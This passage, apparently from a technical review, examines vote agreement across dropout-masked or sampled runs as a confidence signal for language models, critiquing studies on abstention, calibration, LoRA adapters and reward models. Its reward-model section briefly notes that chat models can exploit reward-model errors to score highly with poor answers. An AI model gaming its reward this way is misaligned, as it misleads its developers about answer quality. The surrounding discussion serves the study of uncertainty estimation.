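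Di and colleagues also tested voting on answers that varied through token sampling. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, voting accuracy stayed low even when they raised the number of samples from Qwen3-4B from 100 to 2,000. On 500 other competition problems, the most common of 500 answers was right 86.4% of the time, and the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest was right 83.6% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 87.4%, when they dropped every answer with less than 1.5% of the votes and let the scoring model choose among the rest. The gain over plain voting is small, and they compared several cut-offs on the same problems, but it suggests that votes can be more useful for discarding rare answers than for making the final choice.

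### Wrong answers that stay the same

A consistently wrong answer could mean that the model learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which a model can answer correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on two sets of factual questions:

1. Ask the question once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Keep it only if all six answers are right.
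2. Ask it again after an unusual introduction. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions in a text with a few spelling mistakes.
3. If the greedy answer is now wrong, measure how certain the model is, using the probability of the first token, its lead over the next likeliest token, or semantic entropy over sampled answers.

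The researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it. In one case, Mistral-Instruct named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99, although it gave the expected answer, Scholastic, to the plain question.

Three filters that reject uncertain answers all let many of these errors through. The worst of the three sampled several answers and counted how many were different, which is close to measuring vote agreement. Its answers varied because of token sampling.

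The figures may be somewhat too high, because some of the answers counted as wrong are defensible. On a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area, the expected answer was "biodiversity". Gemma's answer, "species richness", was counted as wrong, although it is the more exact term. Another answer counted as wrong named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 remake.

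The unusual introductions are a further reason for caution, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 56 prompts written to resemble ordinary requests. The models were still highly certain in 9–43% of their errors on questions they could answer. With ten of these prompts, they wrongly answered only about 4–5% of the trivia questions they knew and about 7–11% of those they knew in the other set. Filters based on certainty did well on average but much worse on the highly certain errors, while a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better on these.

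Repeated runs use the same prompt, whether they differ in their dropout masks or their sampled tokens, so wording that causes an error can affect every run. Rewording the question may therefore reveal errors even when the vote is unanimous. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the highly certain errors under the two introductions overlapped by only 7–36%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. This is well above the 2–13% expected by chance, so some errors persist after rewording.

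### Declining to answer when the runs disagree

Instead of returning the most common answer every time, a program can abstain when agreement is below a threshold. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues judge such a system by three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, yield is the share that it answers at all, and trust is the share of its answers that are right:

trust = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong))

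Raising the threshold can only lower accuracy and yield, because it removes answers and never adds any. People raise it hoping to remove more wrong answers than right ones.

For arithmetic, they ran Llama 3 70B 50 times per problem with its default sampling settings and told it not to show its work. The clinical test used the smaller Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 1 to extract three facts from 500 reports on heart patients at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Token sampling produced the variation in both:

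| Task | Trust, loosest threshold | Trust, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Expressions with several operations | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Pumping capacity of the heart | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Abstaining helped in every case, but by very different amounts. For expressions with several operations, about a third of the answers that passed the strictest threshold were still wrong. Plain voting helped much less than abstaining. It did not improve accuracy on the arithmetic, and it raised accuracy for mitral valve leakage only from 0.70 to 0.74.

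Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar contrast for agents, which are models that take several steps and use tools. The agents had to find documents and combine facts from them to answer 200 questions from a set called HotpotQA. Each of four models ran ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7, so the variation again came from sampled tokens. In the last three columns, the first figure is accuracy and the figure in brackets is coverage, the share of questions that the agent answers:

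| Model | One run | Vote of ten | At least 3 of 5 agree | At least 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 78.0% | 83.6% (80.3%) | 86.7% (63.8%) | 88.7% (44.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 83.5% | 85.2% (82.5%) | 87.8% (67.3%) | 88.4% (55.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.1% (75.3%) | 86.9% (62.3%) | 90.2% (48.1%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 71.7% | 71.6% (83.2%) | 72.4% (71.6%) | 74.3% (58.4%) |

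For three of the models, answering only when all five runs agreed raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points but left about half of the questions unanswered. Voting did not improve Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, and abstaining raised it by only two points. More than a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong.

Variation in an agent's actions between runs can also be a sign of errors that its final answers don't reveal. Mehta counted how many different sequences of searches and other actions each agent used in its ten runs. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time when it used at most two sequences, and 41.2% of the time when it used four or more.

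On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent's runs followed at most two sequences of actions, but the majority answer was wrong. Mehta attributes these cases to an early wrong step, such as searching for the wrong person, which commits the agent to a wrong path. This explains a wrong majority only if most runs take the same wrong step.

Consistency and correctness are linked partly because easy questions produce both. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, measured by how often all four models got a question right, the link between varied actions and errors remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. The effect of difficulty matters less to a user who wants a warning, because the difficulty of a new question is usually unknown and agreement is one way to estimate it.

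### Right answers with low agreement

Low agreement often reflects the way a program counts answers. Exact matching can treat equivalent numbers as different answers, just as it can with sentences. If five runs return "2/3", "0.67", "0.667", "66.7%" and "0.6667", every answer means two thirds, but the agreement is only 0.2. Di and colleagues avoid this by grouping mathematically equivalent answers before counting them. Rounded numbers also need a tolerance that fits the question. A tolerance of 0.1% is sensible for a weight in kilograms but too loose for a year.

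A right answer can also count as wrong because its wording differs from the official answer. Mehta examined 52 cases in which an agent behaved consistently on a hard question but seemed to get it wrong. In about 30% of them, the answer was right but worded differently, for instance "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". A single person made these judgements, so the figure is approximate. If such mismatches remain in the test data, unanimous answers look less reliable than they are.

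Some disagreement remains after careful matching. The question may have several good answers, or the wrong answers may be so scattered that the right one wins with a small share of the votes. The noise may also change answers the model would normally get right, especially at a high dropout rate. Low agreement is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

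The link between agreement and accuracy can also depend on the type of question. On 79 questions that required Llama 3.1 70B to follow a chain of facts, Mehta found an average agreement of 76.6% and an accuracy of 75.7%. On 21 yes-or-no questions that compared two things, agreement was lower (62.4%) but accuracy was higher (80.0%). The second group is small, but a single agreement threshold for both types would reject many correct answers to the comparison questions.

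### Turning agreement into a usable confidence

To use agreement as a confidence, one has to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement turn out to be right:

1. Collect questions like those the model will face, with answers that someone has checked. Leave out any that helped to choose the dropout rate or the prompt.
2. Fix everything that affects the vote: the model, the prompt, the number of runs, the dropout rate, the masked layers and the rule for matching answers.
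3. Run the model and sort the questions into bins by agreement. Ten runs allow at most ten values, so each value can be its own bin, and neighbouring bins can be merged if they hold few questions.
4. Measure the share of right answers in each bin. That share is the confidence to report for a new answer with the same agreement.
5. For every possible threshold, work out the coverage and the accuracy of the answers that pass it, and plot one against the other.
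6. Choose a threshold from this curve, then check it on questions that played no part in the choice.

Mehta's results with five runs show why step 4 is necessary. The accuracy for each exact level of agreement follows from the figures for the successive thresholds:

| Model | 3 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | 5 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 85% | 88% |
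| GPT-5 | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 64% | 74% |

For all four models, agreement of 0.6 underestimates the probability that an answer is correct, and agreement of 1.0 overestimates it. With ten runs, Mehta measured expected calibration errors from 0.09 for Llama to 0.17 for Gemini.

The table also shows how step 6 can mislead. GPT-5's answers with at least four matching votes are right 86.9% of the time, but that average includes the unanimous answers. Those with exactly four matching votes are right only 76% of the time. Someone who needs every accepted answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right would accept answers with at least four of five votes matching from Llama or Claude, only unanimous answers from GPT-5, and none from Gemini.

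If the costs are known, they determine the threshold. For example, if a wrong answer costs $50 and asking a person costs $5, answering automatically is worthwhile only in bins where fewer than one answer in ten is wrong. When the limit is a person's time, one can start from the coverage, the share of questions that are answered automatically, and find the accuracy at that level.

Small bins give unreliable figures. If 90 of 100 answers in a bin are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. Even 30 right answers out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Running more masks on the same questions reduces the sampling error in each question's agreement, but it does not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the number of questions.

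Mehta compared fixed agreement rules with thresholds fitted on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%, over 500 random splits. The two did about equally well, and Mehta concludes that agreement works without a calibration set. Users can apply the rule of answering only when all runs agree without labelled data, but they need such data to find out how accurate the rule is for a given model. Its accuracy was 90% with GPT-5 and 74% with Gemini.

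The same comparison shows why a new model needs a new calibration. A new task needs one too, since at the strictest threshold the same Llama model had a trust of 0.88 on multiplication and 0.65 on longer expressions. Masked runs also need a new calibration when the dropout rate changes, because agreement depends on the rate. The same threshold can accept an answer at one rate and reject it at another, even with the same question and trained weights.

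## How well does the method work in language models trained with dropout?

The Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout applies only to networks trained with dropout, so the method should work best in those networks. They include many transformers from the late 2010s, which typically used a dropout rate of 0.1, and newer models with a small added part that was trained with dropout. In most tests so far, the masked runs gave slightly better confidence scores than one ordinary pass but took several times as much computation.

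### Translation and text classification

The early work on translation did not test vote agreement, because whole sentences rarely match. Xiao and colleagues measured how much masked translations differ in order to detect unfamiliar input. When they gave a German-to-English model sentences in Dutch, which shares many words with German, the masked runs disagreed enough to reveal the switch. This did not test whether the translations were right. Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) came closer to that in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, where they compared scores from masked runs with people's ratings of the translations and found a good correlation.

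In text classification, a model picks one label from a fixed list, so votes are easy to count. Shelmanov and colleagues (2021) found in *How Certain Is Your Transformer?* that masked runs helped identify texts a model was likely to misclassify. Their practical value depends on how much information they add to the softmax probability, which a single unmasked pass already provides.

In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) compared Monte Carlo dropout with softmax on five sets of texts, including news articles, product reviews and film reviews. Their classifiers used word vectors from either GloVe, a fixed table of vectors, or BERT, a Google transformer that reads a whole text at once. They applied dropout only to the input of the final layer, so they could run the lower layers once and repeat only the last step 50 times.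 They then computed the average probability of each label and the entropy of the 50 votes. Finally, they removed the 10% to 40% of texts with the highest uncertainty and measured the classifier's performance on the rest.

Dropout gave the best uncertainty scores overall, but plain softmax was competitive and sometimes better. Softmax also ran about ten times faster. On the news articles, the two were similarly well calibrated with BERT vectors, although softmax gave somewhat higher confidences on average. Holm and colleagues did not rescale the softmax with a fitted temperature, which could have improved it. Their dropout was also mild, since the masks left everything below the last layer unchanged.

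Averaging ten masked passes worked about as well as averaging 1,000, and both were noticeably better than a single pass. On the news articles, the F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones into a figure between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, was 0.821 for one pass, 0.862 for ten and 0.857 for 1,000.

### Nineteen models and five dropout settings

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, ran a much broader comparison. They took 19 models with roughly 4 to 355 million weights, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and fine-tuned each on 800 true-or-false items. The test set had 200 items, although the abstract mentions 1,000, which is the total before the split. Half of the items came from each of two tasks:

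- For "memory", the model saw a question, up to 200 characters of a Wikipedia passage and a proposed answer. Wrong answers came from other questions.
- For "reasoning", it saw the start of an everyday scenario and a proposed continuation, which was either the real one or a wrong one.

Each model then answered every test item 100 times under five combinations of dropout rates. The accuracies below are averages over the 19 models:

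| Rate in attention | Rate in feed-forward parts | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Even at a mild dropout rate of 0.1, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. Accuracy over both tasks fell most, from 0.735 to 0.497, in a RoBERTa model already trained on question answering. ALBERT fell from 0.640 to 0.489, and the larger of two DeBERTa models fell from 0.800 to 0.700. Caiado and Hahsler conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is unsuitable for specialised models, and that dropout damages memory but barely affects reasoning.

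The claim about reasoning does not follow, because the models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. Half of the items were true and half false, so guessing gives 50%, and the models averaged 50.8% before any masking. Of the five best models at a rate of 0.1, only the smaller DeBERTa was clearly above chance on reasoning, with 66.9%. The others scored between 46% and 54%, which is within one standard error of chance (about five points with 100 items).

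The memory task is also easier to interpret as reading than as recall, because the prompt includes part of the passage. A wrong answer taken from another question may be off-topic, so a model can often reject it without knowing any facts. The large drop at a rate of 0.6 does show that heavy masking ruins a skill the models had learned. (The paper's conclusion puts the drops at 8.7 points for memory and 2.3 for reasoning, which does not match the averages in its own table.)

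Their measure of stability has a different problem. They computed the accuracy of each pass over all 200 items and took the standard deviation across the 100 passes. This can stay small while many individual answers change, because an answer that turns wrong cancels one that turns right. If 40 of the 200 answers were coin flips and the other 160 never changed, the spread in accuracy would be only

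√(40 × 0.25) / 200 = 1.6 percentage points

The smaller DeBERTa, the most accurate model at a dropout rate of 0.1, has that spread. If all 200 answers were coin flips, accuracy would average 50% with a spread of 3.5 points. ALBERT (48.9%, with a spread of 3.4 points) and the specialised RoBERTa (49.7%, with a spread of 3.1 points) are close to this, so at a rate of 0.1 both may have been nearly guessing anew on every pass.

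At the other extreme, GPT-Neo-125M had a spread of zero. It may have answered "true" to everything, which would give a score of exactly 50%, or the masks may never have taken effect. ALBERT's accuracy varied by 1.3 points even with both dropout rates set to zero, so something else was still random, perhaps a separate dropout layer in front of its classifier.

Between the first two settings, accuracy over both tasks fell by only 1.4 points on average, although the five worst-hit models lost an average of 12 points each. The nine models that did not lose accuracy must therefore have gained more than three points on average. Random masks rarely improve single passes by that much. Caiado and Hahsler set the dropout rates before loading each model, so they may have fine-tuned the models separately for each setting. That could explain the gains, and part of the drop would then come from differences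 in training.

Their accuracies are also for single passes, not for the vote, which can be far more accurate if most passes get each item right. A fair test would compare the accuracy of the unmasked answer with that of the majority answer. The 100 answers per item could also have been used to check whether split votes are more often wrong, for example with AUROC, but the study reports no such test, so it leaves open whether agreement predicts correctness in these models. It does give good reason to compare accuracy with masks on and off before using the method, and to avoid dropout rates far above those used in training.

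### What varies when only an adapter has dropout

People now seldom fine-tune all the weights of a large language model. A common alternative is a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weights trained on top of the frozen model. In the notation of Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, a layer with input x then computes

y = W₀x + (α/r) B A x

W₀ contains the frozen weights. The matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, B expands them again, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter with r = 8 has 65,536.

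Standard software applies dropout to the adapter's input but leaves the input to W₀ alone:

y = W₀x + (α/r) B A (m ⊙ x) / (1 − p)

The mask can also go on the adapter's output, which is where *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) places it for a linear layer. In both versions, the frozen part of the sum is the same in every run. For two masks m₁ and m₂ and the same input x, the difference between the outputs is

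y₁ − y₂ = (α/r) B A ((m₁ − m₂) ⊙ x) / (1 − p)

The frozen weights W₀ cancel out of the difference between two runs when a layer receives the same input in both. Higher layers receive slightly different inputs in each run, and their frozen weights can enlarge the differences, but those weights are identical in every run. If the original model learned something false and fine-tuning did not correct it, all the masked copies inherit the error. In Bayesian terms, the method treats the billions of frozen weights as known exactly and only the adapter weights as uncertain.

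The disturbance from dropout can also be very small. Suppose an adapter adds 2 points to the lead of answer A through 100 inputs that contribute 0.02 each. At p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the lead across masks is √(0.1/0.9) × √(100 × 0.02²) = 0.067. Even if the total lead were only 0.2, it would change sign in about one run in 700. Real contributions partly cancel and pass through many layers, so the disturbance can be larger, but an adapter whose inputs all favor the same answer produces near-unanimous votes almost regardless of the question.

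### Dropout against other Bayesian adapters

Two comparisons from 2026 used the same six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, on science, common sense and reading. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, while Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, used mainly Llama-3.1-8B. Neither counted votes on these questions. They averaged the probabilities over the runs and used the highest average as the confidence. The alternatives to dropout were:

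- **Ensembles:** Zhang and colleagues trained several adapters separately. Lin and colleagues combined versions of one adapter saved at different points of a single training run.
- **Laplace approximation:** After training, this method puts a bell curve around the adapter's weights. The curve is wide in directions in which the weights can change without much effect on the training error.
- **BLoB:** This method learns an average and a variance for the weights in A during training.
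- **Each paper's own method:** Lin and colleagues learn a distribution over a smaller matrix from which they generate A and B. Zhang and colleagues learn how often to mask each part of the adapter.

The results in the table are averages over the six sets of questions. Calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Lower NLL is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply.

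| Method | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | ECE | NLL | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.9% | 18.0 | 1.42 | 85.1% | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| Dropout | 75.6% | 17.3 | 1.31 | 85.2% | 11.2 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble | 75.7% | 15.2 | 1.06 | 85.8% | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| Laplace | 76.1% | 4.8 | 0.57 | 84.5% | 5.5 | 0.78 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1 | 0.53 | 84.5% | 4.7 | 0.43 |
| The paper's own method | 78.0% | 5.0 | 0.56 | 85.1% | 4.1 | 0.43 |

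Dropout did not harm accuracy, but it lowered the calibration error by less than one point in both models. For Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues also rescaled the logits with a single fitted temperature, which lowered the error to 6.4 and needs only one pass per question. On the smallest set, which tests which noun a pronoun refers to, the model with dropout was right 66.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 29.5. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%.

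Overfitting is a likely reason. That set has only 640 training questions, and Zhang and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps with four questions per step, so each question was used about 31 times. Once an adapter has memorised the answers, its masked copies are all confident, even on new questions. Separately trained adapters did only slightly better than dropout, probably because they too share the frozen model and the same few examples.

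These comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a competing method, and their results for the same baseline can differ greatly. For Laplace on Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues report an average calibration error of 4.8 over the six sets, while Zhang and colleagues report 25.4, so the ranking of the Bayesian methods may not be reliable. The two groups agree much better on dropout, reporting 17.3 and 18.5 on the same model, and both found it close to plain fine-tuning.

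The same pattern appears in longer answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Method | Calibration error | NLL | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.2 | 2.17 | 49.8% |
| Dropout | 11.9 | 2.10 | 50.0% |
| Fitted temperature | 10.7 | 1.96 | 49.9% |
| BLoB | 8.4 | 1.21 | 47.2% |
| Laplace | 7.1 | 0.81 | 49.8% |
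| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.8 | 0.51 | 51.1% |

Dropout has twice the calibration error of Bayesian-LoRA here, but the comparison with plain fine-tuning is more useful, and dropout improved on plain fine-tuning by only 0.3 points. The first two columns measure the probabilities of the written-out reasoning. A model can be well calibrated about the next word of a solution and badly calibrated about whether the final answer is right, so these figures don't show how reliable a vote on final answers would be.

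On ordinary Wikipedia text, dropout with four passes lowered the NLL on test data from 1.75 to 1.70 but slightly raised the calibration error, from 1.48 to 1.59. Four passes take about four times as long as one, while Bayesian-LoRA took 2.8 times as long with four samples.

Confidence scores are judged on ranking as well as calibration, and dropout might still rank answers well. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, tested ranking with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on reading comprehension and the other on elementary science. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when right answers are ranked above wrong ones. For a random score, it equals the share of right answers, here nearly 90%. Dropout scored 96.9% on reading and 97.2% on science, against 97.1% and 96.9% for a single pass of the fine-tuned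 model. Both ranked answers well, but the dropout masks added almost nothing. Their version of Laplace scored 65.0% on reading, which is worse than random and another sign that these baselines depend heavily on the implementation.

### Questions unlike the training data

Nothing directly makes dropout masks agree far from the training data, so they should help most on unfamiliar questions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and tested it on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. With dropout, the model answered 41.9% of the computer science questions correctly and had a calibration error of 33.7, which implies an average confidence of roughly 75%. Across the four subjects, the calibration error averaged 35.0 with dropout, 35.5 without it, 17.2 with Laplace and 15.2 with Bayesian-LoRA.

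Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit with Llama-3.1-8B, which they also fine-tuned on elementary science and tested on college chemistry and physics:

| Method | Calibration error, chemistry | Calibration error, physics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| Dropout | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| Separately trained adapters | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Laplace | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Learned masks | 14.6 | 15.5 |

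Separate adapters barely beat dropout on familiar questions but did much better on unfamiliar ones, probably because they differ more from one another than masked copies of one adapter do. The exact gaps are uncertain because each test set had only about 100 questions and the chemistry results varied by several points between repeated runs.

Chun and colleagues tested scores on a related task, separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They compared the highest average probability with the mutual information between answer and mask, which is meant to isolate model uncertainty, the part due to missing knowledge. For the model trained on reading comprehension, the two scored 96.6% and 96.3% on the same precision-recall measure. For the model trained on science questions, mutual information scored 82.4%, below both the highest average probability (89.0%) and the probability from a single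 unmasked pass (89.8%).

### Learning which parts to mask

Zhang and colleagues kept random masks but changed what they mask and how often. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r simple parts, each made from one column bⱼ of B and one row aⱼ of A. Their method switches whole parts on or off:

ΔW = Σⱼ zⱼ bⱼ aⱼ

ΔW is the change to the frozen weights, and zⱼ is 1 if part j is on and 0 if it is off. This method learns a separate probability for each part instead of using one fixed rate, as ordinary dropout would. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit the data, and a penalty keeps them close to a preset value. With r = 8, this adds only 520 trainable numbers to the 4.5 million in the adapter.

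Masks that switched off a fixed number of the eight parts at random did worse than masks with learned probabilities, even at the best number, which differed between tasks. Random masking can therefore improve calibration considerably when training also decides where to mask. This fits the earlier theoretical objection that a fixed dropout rate carries little information about what the data support.

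Some of the benefit may come from training rather than from disagreement between runs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the random masks with their learned averages, a single pass still gave competitive uncertainty scores. Training with learned masks apparently makes the adapter less overconfident, and that improvement remains after the random masks are replaced. Using a single pass would save time, because ten masked runs took six to eight times as long as one pass of an ordinary adapter.

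Their test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, is the closest of these experiments to vote agreement. They drew several settings of the adapter, generated an answer with each and used the share of exactly matching answers as the confidence:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA | 62.6% | 10.1 | 78.4% |
| TFB | 63.5% | 5.5 | 80.7% |
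| BLoB | 64.4% | 4.5 | 81.9% |
| Learned masks | 66.9% | 5.2 | 82.1% |

C-LoRA and TFB also put a distribution on the adapter's weights. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well with all four methods, and for three of them it was close to the actual accuracy even without recalibration. The difference in AUROC between BLoB and learned masks is well within the variation between runs. The experiment included neither ordinary dropout nor a plain adapter with token sampling, so it cannot show how much of the 82% depends on varying the weights. If the answers also involved token sampling, agreement would reflect randomness from both the sampling and the weights.

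Other methods sample complete sets of adapter weights, rather than using masks to set some of the stored weights to zero. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, add random noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving among plausible values instead of settling on one. They report that averaging over these samples matched or beat the leading alternatives in accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

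### Reward models

Developers train chat models using a reward model, which scores how much people would like an answer. A chat model can learn to get high scores for poor answers by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so it would help to know which scores are doubtful.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate that doubt, including dropout. The dropout version starts from a language model trained on pairs of answers, of which people preferred one. The reward for an answer depends on how much more likely that training made it:

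reward = λ ln(probability after training / probability before training) + constant

where λ is a scaling factor and the constant is the same for all answers to a prompt. A dropout layer sits just before the final layer, during both training and use. Twenty masks give twenty rewards for each answer, and the method reports their average plus or minus two standard deviations. If the intervals for two answers do not overlap, the preference counts as confident.

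This rule can give a very different result from a vote. Suppose two answers have average rewards of 1 and 0, and each mask either raises both rewards by 1 or lowers both by 1. The intervals run from about −1 to 3 and from −2 to 2, so they overlap and the preference counts as uncertain. But the first answer has the higher reward under every mask, so vote agreement is 100%. Only the difference between the rewards matters for comparing two answers, and separate intervals don't reflect that a mask often moves both rewards together.

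The researchers trained the models on up to 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. They scored each method by how often it was confident and right, with a penalty for being confident and wrong. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. With general Qwen3 models, dropout and an ensemble of LoRA adapters did better than methods that trained only a small part on top of a frozen model. With models that others had already trained to judge answers, the frozen-model methods improved greatly, and a Bayesian version of the last layer did best in most settings.

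The tests of dropout covered models with up to 4 billion weights and dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The best rate was always 0.05 or 0.1, and most often 0.1. Since that was the highest rate tried, the method might do better with stronger masking. Masking just before the final layer takes little compute, but it cannot test what the layers below have learned. If the model has learned to represent long answers as good ones, every masked version uses that same representation.

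## What happens in language models trained without dropout?

Developers usually don't use dropout in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a large language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A user can still turn on dropout masks afterwards, but the model was not trained to work with them. Runs with different masks may then disagree because the question is hard for the model or because the masks impair the network, and the vote count does not distinguish between these causes.

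### Why developers leave dropout out

A model that reads each passage only once has little chance to overfit, so it has little need for dropout. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), dropout rates have fallen from 0.5 in the early work of Hinton's group to 0.1 in GPT-2, BERT and T5, and LLaMA's developers report no dropout.

In one study, researchers pretrained BERT both without dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.1. They also pretrained Pythia models, which generate text and are openly available, at two sizes, 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, both without dropout and with a rate of 0.3. The models without dropout predicted new text better. The Pythia models without it were also better at picking the grammatical sentence from pairs of nearly identical sentences. BERT without it did better at reading comprehension and marginally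 better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than never using it.

Dropout still helps when text is scarce. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) trained models with fewer than 100 million weights on Simple English Wikipedia, which is small enough for them to overfit. A dropout rate of 0.1 improved perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88. On a much larger collection of web pages, the same rate worsened perplexity slightly, from 2.29 to 2.34. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on during fine-tuning, even for models pretrained without it, because fine-tuning often goes through a small data set several times.

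### Masks that training never prepared for

The Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout does not apply to a model trained without dropout. Dropout training also penalizes variation in a model's output across masks. Without that penalty, masked copies of the model may give different answers even to questions that the full model reliably answers correctly.

Even low rates disturb a network more than they seem to. If a layer's output is the vector h, masking it and dividing by 1 − p changes it by an amount whose typical size, relative to h, is

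√(p / (1 − p))

Dropping one value in a hundred (p = 0.01) shifts the output by about 10% of its length. The shift grows to 33% at p = 0.1 and 50% at p = 0.2, and it happens again in every masked layer.

Networks trained without dropout may also store fewer copies of each fact. Liu, Bauer and Manning tried to change single facts stored in their BERT models. One editing method worked more often in models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an editor has to change them all. If so, a network trained without dropout is more likely to lose a fact when a dropout mask removes part of the network, but the evidence for this is indirect and comes from only one of the two methods.

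The latent reasoning models described earlier fit this pattern. The best dropout rate for those built on Llama was about a tenth of the best rate for those built on GPT-2, which was pretrained with dropout. The models also differ in size and design, so training history may not fully explain the difference.

### Dropping one output in a hundred

The most direct test is in an appendix to *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025). They randomly dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward layers, apparently in Llama-2-7B-chat, the default model for the paper's side experiments. The test used 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, with ten runs per question:

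| Disturbance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.11% |
| Small random numbers added to the layers' values | 70.83% |
| 1% dropout | 67.50% |

Dropout lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, or about 32 questions. The paper gives no margin of error for the drop. A single accuracy of 70% on the full set of questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, but all three rows use the same questions, so the drop is probably less uncertain than that figure suggests.

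Liu, Pourreza and colleagues hypothesize that added noise shifts the values but leaves their information in place, whereas dropout can delete an important unit. That is plausible, but the two disturbances also differ in other ways. The researchers tuned the size of the noise on separate questions but report only one dropout rate, and they did not match the strength of the two.

How often the dropout mask changes may also matter. Yang and Zhang keep their added noise fixed throughout an answer, but they do not state whether they also keep the dropout mask fixed. Standard software draws a new mask at every token. At a dropout rate of 1%, any given unit would then be dropped at least once in 63% of 100-token answers. Changing the added noise at every token lowered accuracy in their test, so redrawing the mask could explain some or all of the accuracy lost with dropout.

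The dropout test measured only accuracy. A method can make answers slightly worse and still be good at showing which ones are wrong. The appendix doesn't report whether the runs with dropout disagreed more on the questions the model got wrong.

### Agreement when masks do damage

A simple model shows how damage can distort the vote. Suppose the masks break the network's reasoning in a share d of the runs, and every broken run gives a different wrong answer. If a share a of the intact runs gives the majority answer, then

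measured agreement = (1 − d) × a

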